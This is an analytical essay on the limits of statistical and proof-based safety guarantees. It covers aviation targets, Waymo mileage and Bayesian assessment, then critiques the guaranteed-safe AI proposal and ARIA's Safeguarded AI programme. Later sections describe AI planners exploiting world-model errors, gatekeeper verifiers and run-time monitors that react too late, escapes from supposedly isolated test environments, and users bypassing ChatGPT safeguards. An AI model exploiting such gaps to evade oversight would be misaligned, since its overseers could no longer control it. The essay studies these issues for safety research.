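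The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave an allowance of one in 10 million per hour for all systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways its systems could fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of the allowance, which is one in a billion per hour.

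Engineers reach the figure by calculation. If three units each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour once in a billion hours on average. The FAA requires separate studies of independence, because a fire or a maintenance mistake can disable several units at once. It also says a calculation alone is generally not enough. Complex software may be impossible to test exhaustively, so developers can systematically check how they wrote the requirements, the design and the code. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. That record supports the whole practice, including the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, more than any particular calculation.

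### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and testers run it for T hours without seeing a failure. The probability of such a run is e^(−λT). At 95% confidence, the testers can reject every rate that makes this probability less than 5%. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also gives the 1% figure for the 300 robot runs in the section on robot motion, since 3/300 is 1%.

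To support a rate of one failure per billion hours, testers need 3 billion failure-free hours. Running continuously, one unit would take about 340,000 years to reach that total, and 10,000 units would take 34 years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to 4.7 billion hours. A system that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 billion hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the target.

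Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem through Bayesian statistics. An assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and treats every value as equally plausible, can calculate the chance that a system with T failure-free hours will survive another t hours:

T / (T + t).

A system that has run for some period without failing has a 50% chance of surviving an equal period ahead. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, it has a 99.9% chance of surviving the next hour, a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice. They concluded that combining them would raise the reliability an assessor could justify, but not nearly enough to support a one-in-a-billion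 claim.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, came to a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They examined two possible ways around the long tests. One was the reliability growth model, a curve that engineers fit to the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix the faults. Suppose a program at first fails once in 1,000 hours, and each fix halves the rate. It needs 20 fixes to reach one failure in a billion hours. Programmers can fix each fault only after a failure has revealed it, so they would wait about a billion hours in total, about half of them for the last failure.

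The other approach was to have separate teams write two versions of a program and run them side by side. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of the failures come from a mistake both teams made, both fail together about once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody had established this independence. Testing for it directly would mean waiting for joint failures, the rare events that the testers were trying to avoid waiting for.

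### Miles driven without a death

In 2013, about 1.09 people died in US traffic per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the rule of three to calculate that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show that automated cars are safe enough before they go on sale.

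Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million, but their figure applies only if nobody dies, and a single death raises it to 435 million. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. The miles also come from many versions of the software, while the rule of three applies only to a single failure rate. If the latest version has driven 20 million miles, those miles alone rule out only rates above 15 deaths per 100 million miles.

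The evidence is much stronger for harms that happen more often. By Waymo's count, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain. Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million earlier miles and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police than human drivers did (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not have to publish comparable mileage.

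The fleet had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), so it was adding about 4 million a week. At that pace, and with the power calculation from the section on weather forecasts, different claims about deaths would need:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers in 2013, if nobody dies | 275 million | 1.3 years |
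| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 80% lower | About 590 million | 2.8 years |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | About 13 billion | 63 years |
| At most one death per billion hours at 25 miles per hour, if nobody dies | 75 billion | 360 years |

A statistical test could therefore show a large improvement on human drivers, at least after the cars are in service. It could not show that the cars meet the aviation target, because that target is about 270 times stricter than the human rate. Driving any of these distances would also not test the cars in conditions they have not met. Waymo notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow, and analysts caution in Quartz (2026) that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

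### The doubt that a proof leaves

A page that Butler maintained for NASA concludes that developers of life-critical systems must use the most rigorous methods available, which means formal methods such as proof, because nobody can measure reliability at the one-in-a-billion level. A proof can establish a one-in-a-billion bound without any testing, but the bound holds only inside the world model.

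Let b be the bound proved in the model. Let ε be the probability that the model is inadequate, meaning that it leaves out or understates some danger in the operating regime. Then

P(harm) = P(harm | adequate) × (1 − ε) + P(harm | inadequate) × ε ≤ b + ε.

With b at one in a billion and ε at one in a thousand, the bound on the probability of harm is 0.001000001. If engineers improve the proof a thousandfold, lowering b to one in a trillion, the bound is still about one in a thousand, but halving ε, their doubt about the model, cuts it almost in half.

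Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) argued in *Probing the Improbable* that when an expert calculates a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe, that figure is the probability only if the argument behind it has no flaw. They used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case and concluded that its risks were larger than the official estimates.

This does not mean the collider was dangerous. A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence but does not make a disaster likely. The simple bound treats harm as certain whenever the model is inadequate. If instead only one inadequate model in a thousand led to harm, the total probability of harm would be about one in a million. Someone would then have to justify the new one-in-a-thousand figure without using the model, because the calculation assumes the model is wrong.

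Engineers also need a way to estimate ε. If they relied on the record of similar models, then by the rule of three they would need 3,000 such models, all adequate, to support an ε of one in a thousand. No field discussed so far has such a record, and Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in all three of the verified systems they examined. Graded rules such as ASME V&V 40 do not produce a probability. In practice ε is someone's judgement, and a careful reviewer might put it at one in ten for a new kind of model.

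The machines all depend on the same model, so running more of them does not reduce the doubt about it. If 1,000 machines each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal flaw, about one would probably fail. If they share the model, most likely none has the flaw, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all of them do.

### Combining prior confidence with operation

Littlewood and Strigini's figure of one half applies to an assessor with no prior opinion. An assessor who has read a proof and reviewed its model has reason to be more confident. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this confidence without stating a full prior distribution, which few people could defend. They state only the belief they are willing to defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with it.

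Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the system cannot fail in the way that matters, because the proof is right and the model is adequate. The assessor says nothing about the remaining 10%. The most pessimistic prior puts all of that 10% on one failure rate, λ. After T hours without a failure, the probability of a failure in the next hour is about

0.1 × λe^(−λT) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−λT)).

A system with a high failure rate λ would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a very low λ would be unlikely to fail in the next hour. After T failure-free hours, the worst case is a λ in between, at about 1/T, which gives a 0.039/T probability of failure in the next hour. Lowering that probability to one in a billion takes 39 million failure-free hours, whereas an assessor with no prior opinion would need a billion. Over a further period as long as the failure-free one, the chance of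 a failure is at most 2.6%, compared with 50% for the assessor with no prior opinion.

The result depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Prior confidence that the system cannot fail | Failure-free hours needed for one in a billion in the next hour |
|---|---|
| 50% | 280 million |
| 90% | 39 million |
| 99% | 3.7 million |
| 99.9% | 370,000 |

The last row corresponds to a one-in-a-thousand doubt about the model. A thousand machines would accumulate the hours in that row in about 15 days, so for some systems a modest doubt is much less damaging than the simple bound implies.

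The assessor needs the prior confidence before the operating hours begin and cannot get it from them. The hours must also come from the conditions in which people will use the system. The machines have to run before anyone has the evidence, and during the first 370,000 hours the chance of a failure can be as high as the original one in a thousand. A company can accept this risk if it can survive a failure and correct the fault, but the method is unsuitable for establishing that an irreversible disaster will not happen.

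The method also supports much less confidence when the assessor cannot claim that the system is perfect. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident only that the failure rate is at most one in a billion. In the worst case, the true rate is just above that limit, and such a system would produce almost the same record as one exactly at the limit. The assessor's confidence in the claim therefore stays at 90%, however many failure-free hours accumulate.

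### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a way to use confidence in perfection before a system has run for long. Consider a reactor with two shutdown systems, either of which can stop it. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B does less and is simple enough for engineers to prove it correct, so it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails when needed. Make the pessimistic assumption that if B is imperfect, it fails whenever A does. Then the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most

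P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect).

If A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imperfect, the product is one in 10 million. Testers could support the figure for A with 30,000 failure-free demands, which is often practical.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs would be unsafe, because a demand that makes one fail may well make the other fail too. But perfection is a property of B as a whole and does not vary between demands, so once A's probability of failure and B's probability of being perfect are fixed, A's failure on a particular demand is no evidence about whether B is perfect. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* adds that an assessor will generally not know the system's true failure probability, but that this architecture makes the assessor's own estimate simple enough for any engineer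 to calculate.

The assessor's doubts about the two channels may still be connected. If the same hydraulic model determined when both channels should act, an error in it could make both act too late. Even a one-in-100,000 chance of such an error would be 100 times the calculated one in 10 million. Testing A on simulated demands would not reveal the error if the simulator used the same model. No number of tests can measure the probability that B is perfect, although one failure can show that it is not.

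### Arguments with independent legs

An argument with several legs supports the same conclusion in different ways, for instance by a proof and by a long record of operation. If each leg has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and the two are independent, both are unsound once in a million. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the probability becomes

ε² + ρε(1 − ε).

If two legs of a safety argument each have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the chance that both are wrong is about one in 10,000. The second leg then reduces the doubt tenfold, instead of the thousandfold it would if the errors were independent.

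Errors in different arguments can be correlated because the arguments share data, assumptions or people. If a proof about a car and a simulation of it both take the braking force from one supplier's data sheet, an error in that sheet undermines both. Before the 1996 blackout, utilities could have replayed a hundred faults in the region's standard model, and every replay would have left out the same controls. A handful of past arguments is too few to estimate the correlation between rare errors, so assessors have to look for common causes one by one, and may miss some.

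The FAA treats any set of hardware failures as a single failure unless engineers can show that they are independent. A reviewer could apply the same rule to safety arguments and count two legs as one until someone has traced their data and assumptions to separate origins. This would disqualify many arguments that appear to have two legs, but it would avoid giving credit for independence that nobody has checked.

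### Wide margins

Engineers can also make a model's errors less likely to matter. The FAA lists safety margins among its design principles, to allow for undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions. If the designers of the braking car assume a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared instead of 8, they must allow twice the stopping distance, 50 metres at 72 km/h. The proof then still holds with worn pads, a wet road and a heavy load, as long as together they don't reduce the braking below 4. The designers don't need to know how likely each of these conditions is.

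A probability calculated from the margin would be unreliable. Suppose measured decelerations average 9 and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value below 4 would then be more than 10 standard deviations from the average, with a probability of less than one in a hundred billion trillion. But this figure assumes the distribution stays normal far beyond any measurement, and all the measurements came from roads without ice. On ice the car still needs 200 metres to stop. The margin covers moderate errors in everything that affects braking, but data from dry roads cannot show how large the worst error will be.

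Designers must also know which direction of error is safe. Assuming weaker brakes makes the car stop earlier, which is safe for the obstacle ahead but may not be for a lorry close behind. The Columbia engineers assumed that Crater's errors would also be on the safe side for a large piece of foam, but no test had shown that.

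## The guaranteed-safe AI proposal and its critics

Wide margins help when engineers know roughly what can go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues want quantitative guarantees for AI systems that work in much more open settings, including systems more capable than people. They argue that testing alone cannot provide such guarantees, because testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

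In the proposal, the AI affects the world only through outputs, such as plans, designs or code, that a verifier has shown to meet the safety specification in the world model. People can then use an AI whose inner workings they do not understand, but they have to trust the world model. How hard that is depends on the task. For an AI that translates programs between programming languages, the model covers the inputs a program may receive and what an attacker can do. For an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate, another of the proposal's examples, the model has to cover the climate's response to interventions nobody has tried.

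### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | World model | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI's training data | Only the AI's behaviour |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Its predictions, against observations |
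| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which describe what happens when someone intervenes | Also whether it gives enough credence to particular models that people have written |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps produced with machine learning | Every part, by expert audit |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics, so that they leave out nothing those laws allow | The proof, and the measured starting conditions |
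| 5 | None: the specification must hold in every possible world | The proof |

The video models that roboticists use to evaluate controllers belong at Level 1. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) points out that such models usually leave out the operating assumptions and uncertainty bounds on which a safety claim depends. The Level 2 check is an improvement, but it mostly tests whether the system has learned what scientists already know. A system could give proper credence to every published model of a drug and still be wrong about a new one.

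A Level 3 audit shows what a model contains, but experts can still misjudge what it leaves out. Before the 1996 blackout, engineers could read every part of the western grid model but did not see that leaving out automatic generation control mattered.

Physics is a much firmer basis, since the known laws are extremely accurate in ordinary conditions. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that must be measured because nobody can deduce them from physical laws. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the computation to be immense. At Level 5 there is nothing to validate, but a verifier can prove little about harm. It can show that an output never contains a command from a forbidden list, but not that nobody gets hurt, because any output leads to an injury in some possible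 world.

One system can use strong models of its own sensors and weaker ones of the people around it. Because a model's assumptions may hold only part of the time, Dalrymple and colleagues want the model, or at least the relevant parts of it, to be open to audit or monitoring during use. If observations contradict it, a trustworthy backup would take over. But run-time monitors can raise the alarm too late, and they check only the variables in the model. The model also has to include everything the AI can reach, and in 2026 some AI test environments that people had assumed were isolated turned out not to be.

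### An error rate for every step

In the bound from the first section, (1 − ε)ⁿ, ε is the model's maximum chance of being wrong at each of n steps. With ε at one in 10,000 and n at 10,000, the guaranteed probability is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

At ten decisions a second, 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. Raising the guarantee for those steps to 99.9% would require an ε of about one in ten million. By the rule of three, supporting that value at 95% confidence takes 30 million independent steps without an error, or 35 days of continuous operation, which is feasible for many machines. By the same calculation, a 99.9% guarantee over a whole year would require 3,000 years of operation.

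The formula is valid only if the error rate ε applies at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only an average error rate for each step, errors at different steps may be mutually exclusive, and the property is guaranteed only with a probability of at least 1 − nε, which is zero in the example. In another respect the formula is too pessimistic, because it counts every model error as a loss of safety, and many errors are harmless.

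Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. If ε is one in 10,000 per step, 99% of the guarantee remains after 100 steps. But after a hundred such periods, 37% remains, unless people use the pauses to find errors in the model or give it new measurements.

The hardest requirement is that ε must hold in the states that the AI itself brings about. If a model is wrong only in one unusual kind of situation, and the testers reach it in one step out of 10,000, the measured ε is one in 10,000. If the AI's plans reach it in one step out of 100, the real ε is a hundred times larger, and the guarantee falls to 37% after 100 steps instead of 10,000. The AI's error rate is at most k times the measured one if it enters no situation more than k times as often as the testers did, but no such k exists if it enters a situation that they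 never entered.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that using powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations, and that developers should assume that conditions will shift. They use this to argue against relying on tests of the AI's behaviour, but the argument applies equally to relying on an ε measured before deployment.

### Planners that find a model's mistakes

Like the robot arm's planner in an earlier example, an AI that plans with a world model tends to choose plans that the model wrongly rates as good. Suppose several plans have the same true cost, and the planner picks the one with the lowest estimated cost. The model's estimates are right on average, but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 plans, the model underestimates the cost of the chosen one by 1.5 on average, with 100 plans by 2.5 and with 1,000 by 3.2. Searching more plans therefore increases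 the error in the chosen plan's estimate, even though the model has not changed.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in learned world models that other researchers had released. In one task, called Wall, the planner has to steer through a door between two rooms. It works in rounds. In each round it samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples the next 300 from around those. The team executed the plan in a simulator after every round:

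| Rounds of planning | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling the whole time. Wherever the team could compare a failed final plan with an earlier successful one for the same problem, the failed plan had the lower predicted cost. The team tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, and in two of those it failed on none.

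The usual safeguards did not catch the bad plans. Scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs separated failing plans from successful ones only slightly better than chance, because the planner had selected futures that were realistic by the model's standards. Keeping every action within the range of the training data reduced the losses on Wall from 52% to 37%, but made no difference in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, because each action in that task was ordinary and only the combination caused the model's prediction errors.

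Tian and colleagues added a small second network that infers from the predicted states which movements could have produced them. The planner avoids plans whose actions don't match, and success on Wall rose from 39% to 76%. The team also traced the failures on Wall to wrong position labels in the training data, which the planner had in effect learned to use. Finding a fault like this helps improve the next model, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the faults that remain.

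The same thing happens when developers train a controller inside a model. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a controller for a humanoid robot learned to fetch a box without touching it, because in the model the box moved towards the robot's distant hand as if an "invisible force" were pulling it. The researchers ran this controller on the real robot, recorded the results and used them to correct the model. This is the right test because it measures the model's errors in the situations that the controller steers towards. A failed attempt to fetch a box does no harm, but developers can't use this test on an AI whose plan could cause a disaster.

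Other experiments found less exploitation. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), the gap between predicted and actual results was small on a task that involved swinging a two-link pendulum upright, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), all the planners overestimated their results by nearly the same amount, and the researchers found no evidence that adding a stronger optimiser to random sampling increased the overestimate. The overestimates did grow with the planning horizon, from about 2.1 at 10 steps to about 2.5 at 30. Short horizons and frequent correction seem to help a good deal, but they are less useful for an AI that makes long plans or takes irreversible actions.

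*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another when the true ranking is the reverse. It shows that if the AI may choose from all policies, including those that change over time, every imperfect model is exploitable, apart from models that happen to rank all policies correctly and cases where all policies are equally good. This result is weaker than it sounds because a single reversal is enough, even between two harmless policies of almost equal value, and a safety proof does not depend on ranking those correctly.

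A nondeterministic model that contains everything the real system can do avoids the problem, however hard the AI searches. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for something like this, a model that overestimates the range of possible effects where feasible. But if the model omits even one dangerous behaviour, a planner that would benefit from the omission is likely to find it. It is therefore not enough for a model to contain every behaviour that testers have measured, as the widened robot models do. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that a model's predictive accuracy alone does not show that the system is safe.

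### Whether the world is too complex

An obvious objection to the proposal is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies.

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI say that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This works for uncertainty that the modellers know about, but it did not work for the networks that Sun and colleagues trained on data without strong cyclones. Those networks gave Hurricane Lee's actual intensity a probability of zero. Engineers can add more uncertainty as a precaution, but if they add too much, no useful plan passes the verifier. A company would then be tempted to narrow the uncertainty until its plans passed.

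They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably. Such an AI must predict the world well, so if it is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible too. The inference has a gap because success at a plan is evidence of accurate prediction along one path, with corrections on the way, while a safety proof needs a model that is right about every path the AI might take. Similarly, a burglar needs only one way into a building and can try another door if the first is locked, but an owner who wants to guarantee that nobody gets in has to know about every door and window. An AI's predictions may also exist only inside a neural network that no expert can audit. And some harms, such as accidents caused by an incompetent AI, do not require reliable planning.

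The last reply is that the objection applies to every approach, since any way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model at least requires people to write them down. This is the strongest reply, because people can then test those assumptions, as Fonseca and colleagues did when they built a tool to test the assumptions behind verified software. But some approaches need fewer assumptions than others. Doctors who test an insulin controller on closely watched patients don't need to predict every failure, since they can step in when one occurs. Dalrymple and colleagues go further and say that if no model is accurate enough to guarantee a property, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any method. That may be true of guarantees given in advance, but people make many systems acceptably safe by noticing and correcting failures, which works as long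 as the failures are survivable.

### Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and the replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody has proved how an engineered system will behave in the physical world. NASA's engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this covered only faults in the program's logic and did not guarantee a successful landing. Dickson expects guarantees about AI to cover at best a rough approximation of its behaviour over short periods. Part of his criticism applies to a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. They define a guarantee relative to a world model and accept bounds on probabilities, so their proposal does not require a failure rate of zero in reality. His point about approximation still matters, because a bound calculated from a rough model may be far from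 the true probability.

Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Proving that a new sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a whole cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium engineered to be simple. Even with a perfect simulator, researchers would need data about the body's starting state that nobody can collect. Dickson also doubts that AI will close this gap in time, since an AI that could do so might already be one that people need protection from.

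The example covers two proposals from Dalrymple and colleagues' paper. The first is a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the forbidden sequences are on a list, the proof is largely about software that compares strings of letters, and engineers could plausibly produce it. The proof would not cover a customer who orders harmless fragments from several companies and joins them. The second proposal is an AI that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit. Dickson's objection to this proposal is very strong, because the biological knowledge needed for such verification does not exist.

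He also raises a practical problem. Someone who receives a proof about a machine still has to verify that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, with no altered circuit or hidden fault. People who use an AI over the internet would have to take the company's word for this or rely on inspectors.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, makes a similar case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one approach among several. But he thinks that dividing the problem into a world model, a specification and a verifier only moves the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend their time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. He adds that neural networks are far too large to verify, and that proofs which treat a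 computer's rounded numbers as exact can be irrelevant to the real program.

The objection about size has less force against a verifier that checks an AI's outputs, since a short program can come with a proof even if the network that wrote it cannot. The remark about moving the problem is correct, but moving a problem can make it easier. Joar Skalse, one of the proposal's two lead authors, illustrates this with chess. Suppose developers want to be sure that a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. They could ask people to play against it, but those people might miss a winning strategy. They could instead train a network to predict the rules of chess, which is much easier than learning to play well. After measuring how often the network is wrong, they could prove that the program can't lose within that many moves under the predicted rules. If a real game contradicted a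 prediction, they could stop the program.

Skalse acknowledges that the chess program might steer towards situations where the model is wrong, and that he has in mind situations similar to the training data. Chess is also a favourable example, because a wrong prediction loses at most a game and the rules are few and fixed, unlike those that determine what happens after an AI publishes a message or alters a drug.

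Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, answers the critics by arguing that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones with verification in mind. He also argues that physicists have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models built on it. People who replied to him pointed out that knowing the basic laws doesn't mean being able to calculate with them. Engineers usually rely on measurements at the scale they care about, as car makers do when they test brakes instead of deriving friction from quantum mechanics.

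Omohundro's more modest aim is easier to defend. He mainly wants to protect infrastructure, such as software, encryption and computer hardware, from attack by powerful AI. Proving that a program resists a certain class of attacks is a large engineering project, but it only requires a model of that program and of what the attackers can do. Nobody knows how to begin proving that an AI will never harm any system in the world, which would require a model of every system it might affect, including their undiscovered faults.

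### Using many theories instead of one

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, favours an AI that keeps many theories of the world and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that predict the data well. In 2024, he and colleagues proposed using these weighted theories to bound the probability of harm.

The basic idea takes one line of algebra. Suppose the true theory is among those the AI considers and currently has a weight of q. The average probability of harm over all the theories is at least q times the true probability, because the other theories can only add to it. Therefore

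true probability of harm ≤ average probability of harm / q.

If the average is one in 10,000 and q is 1%, the true probability is at most 1%.

Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows the true probability of harm. A cautious AI can instead use the most pessimistic theory that still has a reasonable weight. If the true theory starts with a weight of w, the chance that its weight ever falls below δw as data come in is at most δ. With w at one in 1,000 and δ at 1%, the cutoff is one in 100,000. Suppose the AI acts only when every theory above the cutoff puts the probability of harm at one in a million or less. Then, with 99% confidence, the true theory has been among them throughout, so the true probability of harm was also one in a million or less each time the AI acted.

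An AI can change its own surroundings, and this argument addresses that problem better than a measured error rate does. The true theory gives the right probabilities in every situation, including those no tester created, so the argument does not require future data to resemble past data.

A 1% chance remains that the true theory has dropped below the cutoff. To reduce that chance to one in a million, the AI would have to lower the cutoff to one in a billion. But as many as a billion theories could then have enough weight to count, and any one of them could block an action. Unless most of those theories agree about what is safe, the AI will do almost nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that calculating the weights exactly is usually impossible. They propose approximations that converge on the right answer as computing power increases, but this gives no guarantee about the error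 when the AI has to decide.

Most importantly, the list has to include the true theory or one that makes the same predictions. Otherwise, w is zero and the bound no longer holds. The data will then favour whichever false theory fits best, just as more measurements narrowed the uncertainty around the wrong efficiency in O'Hagan's straight-line model. If an AI considers a thousand theories of braking but none accounts for ice, it can observe a million stops on dry roads and become almost certain that the car will stop on an icy one. Including a very broad range of theories makes this less likely but reduces the starting weight of each, so the cutoff has to be lower.

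### The ARIA programme changes course

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When it began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

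In November 2025, the programme cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. He decided to put more effort into the tools that such models could use to write and check proofs. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

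The programme's revised plan of May 2026, by its new director, Nora Ammann (*Safeguarded AI*), confirms the change. It moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

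These changes fit Omohundro's side of the argument about proofs, which AI has made easier to produce sooner than ARIA expected. They do little to answer the critics' main objection. Ammann recognises that as AI takes over proving, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. But checking whether observations fit the model is listed, under run-time monitoring, as one of six abilities for the tools that people will use to work with AI. None of the programme's four technical areas for tooling is devoted to collecting data and testing models against it before use.

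Starting with cybersecurity makes this gap less serious, because people designed the software and wrote down most of its rules, and testers can attack the finished product. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew on board. Her list of possible applications includes checking that multicore processors conform to their memory models. It also includes power grids, medical devices, aircraft and epidemics, for which the programme would need measurements that no theorem prover can supply.
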